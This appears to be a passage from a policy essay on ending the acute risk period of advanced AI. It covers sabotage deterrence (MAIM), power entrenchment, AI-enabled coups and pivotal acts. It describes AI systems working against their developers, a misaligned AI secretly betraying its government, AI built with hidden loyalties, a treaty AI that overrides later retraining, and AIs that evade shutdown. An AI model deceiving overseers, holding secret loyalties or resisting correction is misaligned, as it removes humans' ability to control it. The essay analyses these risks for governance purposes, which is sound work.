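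Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a bid. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objected in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this leaves almost no margin for error. He also expected developers to approach the line in steps that would each be too small to justify an attack. So far, AI's share of the research at leading laboratories has grown gradually, as he expected, and no single day stands out as the time when a rival should have acted.

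Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about vagueness. But everyone would notice an attack that took down the power grid, while governments might still be arguing about whether a training run was a bid for dominance after it had ended.

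Rivals could have little time to decide whether to sabotage a leading AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in the three months a rival might take to confirm its suspicions. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect it to take months to years to get from automated research to superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. Abecassis and Arnold think it could take much less time.

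### Whether sabotage would work, and what it might start

Even a well-timed attack might only slow the project. Abecassis points out that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage, and that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed their progress but didn't stop it. Michael Mazarr of RAND adds that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

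A delay could still greatly help the saboteur. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China would lose its standing because of a gap in capabilities, and that the United States reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically be enough to cause that loss. If the leader is three months ahead, sabotage that delays it by three months removes the lead. But the leader would then have strong reason to retaliate in kind, and both governments would have to keep attacking for as long as the race lasted.

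Sabotage could also start a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (Wildeford and Delaney) notes that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then decide against sabotage because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr fears that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

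Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They think a race without agreed levels of escalation would be worse. They are right that governments will spy on each other's laboratories whatever anyone recommends. But a public policy of preventive attack would add to the danger, because military planners would prepare for it and developers would respond by hiding or fortifying their data centers.

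Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the situation of the AI superpowers. Abecassis asked that spring why, if so, nobody could see any threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Early in 2026, Mazarr found neither superpower's government thinking in these terms. The prediction of sabotage is therefore a reasonable warning about what an obvious bid for dominance might provoke, but the evidence that governments already act on it is weak.

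### An illustrative decision about sabotage

Suppose a rival government thinks the bid has a 40 percent chance of success and counts that success as a loss of 100. In this example, sabotage always works. It brings a certain loss of 5 and a 10 percent risk of a war, which the government counts as a loss of 200.

expected loss from waiting: 0.40 × 100 = 40

expected cost of sabotage: 5 + 0.10 × 200 = 25

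The rival sabotages the project. If credible limits on the system would halve the loss to 50, waiting costs only 20, and the rival refrains. Other changes to the example can also reverse the decision:

| Situation | Waiting | Sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 25 | Sabotage |
| Rival only half believes there is a bid | 20 | 25 | Refrain |
| Credible limits halve the loss | 20 | 25 | Refrain |
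| Credible limits, but a 10 percent chance that the AI escapes control, with a loss of 100 | 30 | 25 | Sabotage |
| Original example, but sabotage fails half the time | 40 | 45 | Refrain |
| Original example, but the risk of war is 20 percent | 40 | 45 | Refrain |

The second row shows how an announcement can change a rival's choice. A rival that only suspects a bid for dominance has reason to wait, but a speech about a decisive lead could remove its doubt and make sabotage worthwhile. If the announcement also convinced the rival that the system had real limits, waiting would again be the better choice. The effect depends on whether rivals find the ambition or the limits easier to believe.

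Rivals would have to be fairly sure that the limits will hold. In this example, the rival refrains from sabotage only if its loss from a successful bid is below 62.5. If it thinks the limits will hold with probability *b*, that loss is 100 − 50*b*, so it must be more than 75 percent confident in them. A friendly statement from a foreign ministry is unlikely to make it that confident.

Political promises also do nothing about an AI that escapes its operators, which is why the rival attacks in the fourth row. To avoid attack, a defender has to convince other governments both that its intentions are good and that its AI is safe. These claims need different evidence. Inspectors can check who is allowed to give the system orders, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a superintelligent system will obey those orders.

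In the last two rows, the bidder avoids sabotage either by backing up its work so that attacks usually fail, or by threatening retaliation, which doubles the risk that an attack leads to war. Both methods work in the table because the rival knows the numbers and calculates calmly. If the rival attacks anyway, because it has misjudged the risk or its leaders can't bear to lose, the threat will have made war twice as likely.

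### Making the limits believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this strategy restraint. It is difficult partly because a peaceful country and an aggressive one would make the same promises while they were still vulnerable. The aggressive country would gain more from avoiding an early attack by its rivals, because it could dominate them later. A sacrifice therefore proves little if the country loses just as much whatever it does afterward.

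A penalty that falls only on a country that breaks its promise is more convincing. In Patell and Guest's model, such a penalty stops an aggressive country only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't large enough, since a country that dominates the world no longer needs other governments to trust it.

They suggest that the United States could instead put something valuable out of its own reach. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Money would work less well because a deposit of $1 trillion, about 3 percent of current American annual output, would be only 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

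Another of their suggestions goes back to Drexler, who in 1987 described "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent offensive use. Such a shield might fire only after detecting an attack. Rivals would have to verify that the constraint was real, that nobody could trick the sensors, and that the owner had no large stock of ordinary weapons elsewhere. A simpler constraint is easier to trust. For example, a missile that switches itself off outside its own country's airspace only has to detect its location, not determine who started a war.

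Intentions can also change. A Chinese official who trusted the current American president might still worry about the next one, or about what the same president would want after gaining so much power. Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance would be very hard if a rival were sure that American dominance was coming. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals doubt that AI can deliver such dominance. Restraint then only has to keep rivals' fear below the point where they would attack.

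### When a shield looks like a weapon

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma can arise even among governments that want only to be safe. When a country builds up its defenses, its neighbors arm themselves in response, and the country takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

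Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is greatest when attack is easier and the preparations look alike. It nearly disappears when defense is easier and everyone can see that a country is only defending itself. If attack is easier but the preparations look different, peaceful governments can at least show that they are peaceful by what they build.

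Buterin's air filters are plainly defensive, but AI that finds software flaws is much harder to classify. A fortified data center looks defensive, but it might be protecting hospital records or a bid for superintelligence. Drexler's full set of security services would be hard to distinguish from preparation for conquest, even if its designers had peaceful aims.

The American missile shield of the 1980s shows how a defensive plan can frighten a rival. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to intercept nuclear missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He conceded in the same speech that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country.

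Andropov's fear made sense even if the shield was imperfect, because an imperfect shield is more useful to a country that strikes first. Suppose it stopped 90 percent of incoming warheads. In a full Soviet attack with 10,000 warheads, 1,000 would get through, too many for the shield to protect the country. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 95 percent of the Soviet warheads, only 500 would remain to retaliate, and 50 would get through.

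Reagan offered to share the technology. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't share even milking machines. The two leaders had come close to agreeing on enormous cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but the talks collapsed over whether to confine work on the shield to laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible, so the plan helped block an agreement without providing the protection. The two countries signed a narrower treaty the following year.

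The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop the shield, however. It still had thousands of warheads and years in which to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that a race to AGI would lack this safety. In its nuclear comparison, *V* is the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking first becomes worthwhile when *V* reaches

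(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy makes a strike worthwhile if the prize is worth at least about 122. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize has to be worth at least 9,100. Reliable retaliation therefore makes it safe to wait. In the model's AGI race, the winner is assumed to dominate the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and waiting is not safe.

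That assumption may be too strong. Wildeford and Delaney think countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a more advanced AI power. If so, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and rivals would have less reason to start a war over it. This gives anyone planning worldwide defenses an uncomfortable reason to leave other countries' nuclear deterrents alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call a missile shield that stops an enemy from striking back defensive, but they still list it among the possible "superweapons".

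### Gradual, shared and transparent services

Building the services gradually could help, because rivals would have time to respond without attacking. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment when one country gains control. But small steps can also hide a large shift. If the bid in the earlier example took ten steps, each raising its chance of success by four percentage points, the rival would lose only 4 by allowing any one step but 40 by allowing them all. It would lose 25 through sabotage, so a rival that judged each step separately would never act. A rival that looked ahead might attack at the beginning, before the project had much protection.

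AI services introduced gradually therefore avoid the problem only if rivals keep pace or gain their own protection in the meantime. Software repairs that reach every country at about the same time meet this condition fairly well, but a worldwide surveillance system run by one country doesn't, even if it grows slowly.

Sharing the services would provide that protection, but a promise to share them later requires trust. Gorbachev had no reason to rely on technology that he would receive only after the Americans had finished it. A government needs less trust if it already has engineers inside the project or the power to stop it. Plan A similarly puts each side's data centers within the other's reach. This would still leave out countries that have no such access or power. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it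 lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading systems, so an agreement between the United States and China could make Russia more afraid.

Transparency lets a builder prove that a system has limits, if it has them. But inspectors who found a system that could disarm their country would confirm their government's worst fears and learn where the system is. Inspection therefore puts useful pressure on designers to build a system that other governments could tolerate.

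Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about how exposed AI facilities should be. Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI industry so that a first strike could not disable it, and he would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over winning the race or restricting it.

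Hardening hospitals, power grids and the computers that run everyday services makes a country safer without giving it much power over anyone else. But hardening the few data centers that could train a superintelligence looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, so governments should probably leave those open to inspection. The same chips can run everyday services and train a superintelligence, so the division won't be perfect, but it would let a peaceful country behave differently from an aggressive one.

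### Keeping the plan secret

A defender might try to avoid the threat of sabotage by not announcing its plans. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hides the state of its AI development, hardens its facilities and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without clear lines and agreed levels of escalation.

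Secrecy can protect the early stages of Drexler's plan, because design contests take place on computers. In the later stages, other governments would notice inspectors asking to enter their laboratories, or new security equipment on their territory, so the builders would have to reveal the plan well before the defenses worked. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rumors alone could make a rival fear that a bid for dominance was under way.

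A late discovery would be especially dangerous because the rival would have little time to learn what the system could do and good reason to assume the worst. Drexler warns in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a country that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might respond in extreme ways. If the builders had also spread false information to make their progress look slower, as Arnold thinks governments might, the rival would have no reason to believe them when they later described the system's limits.

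In the earlier example, a rival that learned of credible limits would leave the project alone, but limits the builders kept secret could not reassure anyone. Secrecy is therefore most useful to builders whose plans would provoke an attack if rivals knew about them. Rival governments can infer this too, and would treat secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance.

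## A small committee in control of the strongest AI

If rivals neither sabotage the project nor finish first, a small group ends up directing the strongest AI in the world. They may want only to end the acute risk period. But others could find it very hard to take the AI away from them afterward, because a system that can defeat a hostile superintelligence can probably also defy a court or defeat an army.

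### The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticized, has a second ending in which humanity survives. In October 2027, safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, suspect that the company's AI, Agent-4, is working against them. Somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but give up after employees protest.

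The committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. If two members had switched sides, OpenBrain would have kept using Agent-4, which in the darker ending leads to everyone's death.

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so the President gets it more computing power. The Defense Production Act lets the American government direct private industry for national defense. The President uses it to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals. Members can also read all of each other's queries to the AIs, so that nobody can plot with one in secret.

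| Event in the story | Who agrees to it | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|
| The White House creates the committee | OpenBrain | Congress, and the foreign governments demanding a pause |
| The President closes five rival projects | Their leaders, in return for concessions | Voters and other countries |
| The President chooses to defeat China rather than make a deal | The President's advisers and the committee, after discussion | China and Congress |
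| The United States and China sign a treaty | Both governments, but China's leaders don't know its real terms | The public, which hears a false version |
| A world government forms under American control | The countries that join | The Chinese government, which a coup has removed |

The people in charge mostly seek consent from those who could obstruct them. OpenBrain's employees can stop work, and the rival companies own computers that the President wants. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal help from its AI, partly because some members are idealists and partly because others might leak an unfair decision. Voters have less leverage, and when they ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts and gives no details.

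The treaty is the most troubling step. The Chinese AI is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own government. The American AI accepts and reports the whole deal to the White House. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. That AI puts the secret terms ahead of any later order or retraining. This ends the race but prevents future governments from changing the terms, even if they discover them.

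By 2030 the committee has to choose between giving up its power and using the AI to keep it, probably forever. Kokotajlo and his co-authors find both outcomes plausible. They do not recommend this path and consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. Their later Plan A spreads control among more companies and countries.

The scenario's single dominant company now looks unrealistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) noted at the start of 2026 that several companies were competing for the lead, and imagined two competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. A committee in charge of one of them would have much less power. It would have to absorb, persuade or shut down the others before it could end the danger, and a government in a hurry might not wait for the companies to agree.

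### How a security system entrenches the people who run it

Drexler left the entrenchment of constitutional orders an open question, and Yudkowsky pressed Critch about who would run his emitters. Entrenchment could happen even if nobody intended it. For example, it could happen if an agency staffed entirely by honest people used superintelligent services to find and stop secret AI projects anywhere in the world.

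To find hidden chips, the agency monitors electricity use, shipments and the movements of AI researchers. If some projects still escape notice, it will want to read private messages too. The same records would show which officials are talking to journalists and who is organizing against the agency.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a threat. At first the agency might look only for large training runs without a permit. After a few projects evade it, the agency might also ban teaching people how to evade it, which could cover a newspaper article about gaps in the monitoring. Even a political party that promised to abolish the agency could count as a threat, because the agency would honestly expect abolition to bring back the risk of extinction. There is a real safety argument for each extension. The agency would also have a reason to keep the exact definition secret, since publishing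 it would help evaders, so outsiders couldn't easily check how far the agency had stretched it.

The agency then shuts down every unauthorized project that could produce an AI as strong as its own. This is its job, but it leaves courts, newspapers, opposition parties and other governments with weaker AI for investigating or resisting the agency. A judge could order the agency to stop, but its services may protect the court's computers, and the soldiers who would enforce the order may depend on them for communications and weapons. If so, nobody outside the agency can overrule it, even if its staff have never broken a law.

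Ordinary police forces also watch people and decide what looks suspicious, yet many countries keep their police under control. This is partly because the police don't supply everyone else's equipment, and partly because officers can refuse orders.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Advanced AI could remove this last check even in established democracies, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. Suppose an illegal order needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing it or leaking it. The chance that nobody does is

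0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

People watch what others do, so refusals tend to come in waves, but a smaller group still has fewer people who might start a wave.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for a small group to use AI to seize power. In one, leaders openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of the agency in the example might replace human inspectors and guards with AI and put the head's own office at the top of its chain of command. This could be legal and could look like a sensible way to save money.

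Someone could also build secret loyalties into an AI. The report's example is military robots that pass security tests but obey a hidden master. In *AI 2027*, a chief executive could order the current AIs to make the next generation secretly obedient, and later generations might pass the loyalty on. Auditors would have to find a loyalty that a very capable designer had hidden.

Finally, a few officials could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This route is the hardest for a security project to close, because an AI that can design a pathogen should not be available to everyone. Any responsible project will restrict access, which gives the people who keep it an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos created a mild version of this problem.

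The report recommends that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. Sharing makes exclusive access less likely, but each additional group adds a risk of theft or misuse. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent groups use the strongest AI for defense and oversight while restricting its most dangerous abilities for everyone, including the project's own leaders.

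A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a human coup could also help a misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. That risk gives ambitious leaders a selfish reason to hesitate. In *AI 2027*, some committee members hold back partly because they fear the AIs would betray them.

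### Acting without deciding the future

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a small group will probably have to act anyway, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he argues that such a group should protect the future without choosing what it will be like. If the ancient Romans had made their morals permanent, later people could never have corrected them. People today should expect to be wrong about some things too.

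Like MIRI's 2017 outline, his plan puts ending the acute risk ahead of any lasting decisions. The group would then hand the larger questions to a process that lets people's values improve. He is optimistic about this later stage because people are good at solving hard problems when a mistake won't kill them. He also thinks anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and so would tend to see why they shouldn't impose their own views.

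This answers the charge that everyone who favors a pivotal act wants to rule the world, but it is less convincing about who would hold the power. Soares bases much of his confidence on the alignment researchers he knows, but in *AI 2027* the researchers work for a committee of politicians and executives. A president who hires people wise enough to solve alignment may still not be wise enough to give up the result.

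One reader of the essay objected that no neutral process for handing over the future exists, because somebody has to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them, and those choices reflect the chooser's values. Another commenter replied that people agree more than this suggests on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and can live differently where they disagree. The objection is correct but does little to weaken Soares's advice, because a process that later generations can amend leaves far more room for correcting the founders' mistakes than one they can't. Later generations couldn't amend the treaty in *AI 2027*, because its enforcement would override every later instruction.

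Soares also doubts that committees would design the future well, judging by how they perform today. But a group small and united enough to act quickly has fewer members who might object if its leader decides not to hand over power.

### Why the controllers might still be in a hurry

Soares's plan assumes that the controllers will have time once they have stopped all rival projects. *A pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time*, a post on LessWrong, describes how they might not. In its story, a limited AI uploads a group of people whose intelligence had already been enhanced, and removes all outside competition. The newest and most capable members then realize that their values have drifted from those of the older members, who could discover this at any moment and take away their power. So the newer members rush to build an AI that will rule permanently, with goals that nobody has properly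 analyzed.

The details are exotic, but the problem could arise in any group whose members distrust one another. Suppose one faction on a committee thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that its opponents will seize control. It could launch a permanent ruling AI now with an 80 percent chance of success, or wait *T* years for a design that is certain to work. If it regards a takeover by its opponents as being as bad as a failed launch, waiting is better only if

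0.9ᵀ > 0.8

which means that *T* must be less than about 2.1 years. If the research needs ten years, the faction will accept a one-in-five chance of disaster, although no rival laboratory exists anywhere in the world.

Soares would consider this a terrible mistake, and it would be one for humanity, but each faction may see it as self-defense. An upcoming election, an aging leader or a rumor of a purge could have the same effect. United Nations authorization wouldn't remove the problem if the governments on the project's board expected one another to cheat.

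The problem would be worse if the committee's members thought much faster than other people. The fifty uploaded researchers in the LessWrong glossary's example would experience 10,000 years in each calendar year. In that time they could quarrel, form factions and change their minds about what is good, and nobody outside could intervene quickly enough to help.

A pivotal act needs a way to prevent sudden seizures of power by committee members as well as by outsiders. If no faction can take over within a few years, the others can safely wait.

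### Comparing the safeguards

Divided control is the most obvious protection. The committee in *AI 2027* requires its members to approve important changes together and lets them read one another's conversations with the AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board with binding authority, protected channels for dissent, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff can trigger. Letting staff pause the work is especially useful because they may notice a problem before the board does and have less to gain from hiding it.

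A committee protects outsiders only while its members disagree or have some reason to care about them. Ten executives and ten officials from one country could share control fairly among themselves and still take it from everyone else. One faction could also remove the others. Independent courts and legislatures need the means to intervene before either happens, including access to AI that the committee doesn't control.

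Another protection is to make the committee's power expire unless it is renewed. In a proposal reported by Slashdot, a regulator would have to keep renewing each AI chip's digital license, much as Plan A's chips would depend on a rival country's permission. If several independent bodies had to approve each renewal, a committee that lost their support would lose its AI without the use of force. But the licensing system would be a tempting target for criminals, and whoever controlled it would also have great power.

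Expiry matters even if the first controllers are trustworthy. Suppose a new group takes over every four years, and each has a 95 percent chance of using its power responsibly. The chance that every group does so is

after two terms: 0.95² ≈ 90 percent

after twelve terms: 0.95¹² ≈ 54 percent

An agency that closes after eight years avoids most of this risk. But if AI is still dangerous by then, closing the agency would expose the world to that danger again, so legislators will probably keep extending its life. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the rest lapse in 2020, much later than most people would have guessed in 2001.

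The controllers may ignore a deadline if nobody outside can enforce it. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would give several states that ability. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites and use them mainly to develop safe AI and defenses. A minority of its members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch the chips off remotely. If that failed, individual states could attack the sites, which would be far from cities. MAIM's idea is to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, and MSADS extends that threat to the international organization itself.

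If the organization had 20 members, six could trigger the switch. Anyone who wanted to misuse the AI would need at least 15 members to go along, so a majority would not be enough. But any six could also try to win an unrelated dispute by threatening to switch off services that hospitals and power companies relied on. Keeping everyday services on separate chips would make this threat much weaker.

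Governments would also hold the switches, so a president who used AI to seize power at home would control that country's switch. MSADS would therefore protect countries from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own rulers. To restrain those rulers, citizens would still need courts, elections and officials willing to refuse orders.

No one today has a single switch that can stop AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers, and researchers don't know whether people could stop one designed to evade them. Gathering the chips in a few places would make them easier to turn off, but turning them off would not stop weapons or robots that an AI had already built. The states would therefore have to use their switches early, when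 they might still disagree about whether anything was wrong.

### Developers' rules against helping to seize power

An AI that replaces government workers could also refuse some of the orders that those workers would have refused. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The rule applies to requests from Anthropic too. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them accountable, and whether they are acting openly.

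In the late 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to allow anyone to use its models for mass surveillance or to weaken people's participation in civic life. It also states that humanity should control how AI is used.

These rules are worth having, but they work only if the model follows them and the developer keeps them. A company planning a coup could retrain its AI first. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its general models and acknowledged that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Outsiders would need to inspect the models that the company and the government use, not only the ones the public can buy.

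The rules also work best against obvious crimes. An AI might refuse to help one company melt every GPU on Earth, since that would be unprecedented and illegitimate. It would find it harder to object to the events in *AI 2027*, in which the President uses an existing law, the companies sign agreements and the committee lets the election go ahead. Each request could look lawful, even as the committee gained control of the strongest AI.

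### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who could set limits on a powerful AI service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible.

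On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defense work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. In *AI 2027*, the President uses the same law against rival laboratories. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

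Hegseth had said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's veto was weaker than that suggests, because its restrictions were only contract terms. The company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied that the department wanted AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the two sides wanted much the same limits and disagreed mainly about who should set them.

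The government had a reasonable argument about authority. According to MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that control of the military belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's leadership, and Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup. But Anthropic was trying to withhold its product from two uses, which is much less than directing the army, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Punishing a company for such a refusal removes one of the few outside checks on how a government uses AI.

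Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic made under separate laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

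Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI is at the hearing in May. This is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since every supplier's models are unpredictable. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. If distrust is enough, an official can exclude almost any supplier that publicly disagrees with him.

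On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

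American courts can still overrule the government, as Lin showed, but they are slow. The appeals court ruled 210 days after Trump's order. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only about six months after the Oversight Committee is created. Courts also tend to defer to officials in an emergency. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A government trying to stop a rogue AI would probably get at least as much deference.

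Having several AI suppliers is only a partial safeguard. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one company, so that no single developer can plant a secret loyalty in all of them. But Hegseth could reject Anthropic's limits because he had other suppliers. Congress could prevent this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. These limits would apply to every supplier, and neither a company nor a defense secretary could drop them alone.

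## When a defensive service amounts to a pivotal act

Anyone planning to end the acute risk period has to answer six questions. The answers differ greatly across seven cases, from the machines that melt AI chips to the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

| Case | What it prevents, and for how long | Who acts | AI it needs | Consent and coercion | When people can correct mistakes | How rivals respond |
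|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting every AI chip | Any rival AGI, while the machines keep running | One developer | Able to design molecular machines | Coerces every chip owner | Before release | Race, raid or attack |
| Drexler's AI-stable world | Takeover by a hostile AI, indefinitely | Left open | Superintelligent services | Hopes for consent, but has to inspect states' laboratories | During design, much less once entrenched | Resist, unless they share control |
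| Many aligned systems | Part of the risk, more each year | Companies and governments | Today's and its successors | Mostly willing buyers | Until some AI can win outright | Buy and copy |
| Critch's shutdown system | A rogue AI that someone has detected | Many states and companies | A detector nobody can build yet | Each state at home, with no answer for refusers | At each stage of installation | Copy switches, fear emitters aimed abroad |
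| Repairing software | Attacks through known flaws, until models find more | AI and software companies | Models of 2026 | Owners accept updates | Almost always | Take the repairs, distrust the lead |
| Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance | One state's sole control, while others believe the threat | Rival governments | None beyond today's | Coerces the bidder | Until sabotage becomes war | Hide, harden or retaliate |
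| The Oversight Committee | All rival AI, perhaps forever | Ten to twenty executives and officials | Aligned superintelligence | Asks those who could obstruct it | Until the treaty chips are in place | Bargain, then lose power |

Of these, only melting the chips, the AI-stable world and the committee would end the danger by themselves if they worked. All three also reach a stage where people can hardly correct a mistake, because protection strong enough to survive a hostile superintelligence is also hard for people to remove. Software repairs are easy to reverse partly because so little depends on any one of them.

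The most important gap in the table is under "Who acts" for Drexler's proposal, because filling it in would change the answers about consent, correction and rivals.

### The definition on Arbital

Whether Drexler's services would be a pivotal act depends partly on what the term means. Yudkowsky's glossary page calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. The page first appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and is now on LessWrong. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, complained that most people had picked up the term from context and never read the page.

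Yudkowsky kept the definition of "pivotal act" narrow because people whose project turns out to matter less than they hoped are tempted to argue that it is still relevant. For example, a theorem prover would help mathematics, which helps alignment research, but so do many other things. He treats the argument that a project adds a little to a large pool of good things as a warning sign. Uploading fifty researchers qualifies as a pivotal act because there would otherwise be no uploads at all.

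Until November 2021, the term "pivotal act" also covered disasters, such as an AI destroying humanity. An editor then narrowed the term, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to exclude disasters and called them "existential catastrophes" instead. The editor made the change because people who asked how hard pivotal acts were wanted to know about saving the world, which seemed far harder than destroying it.

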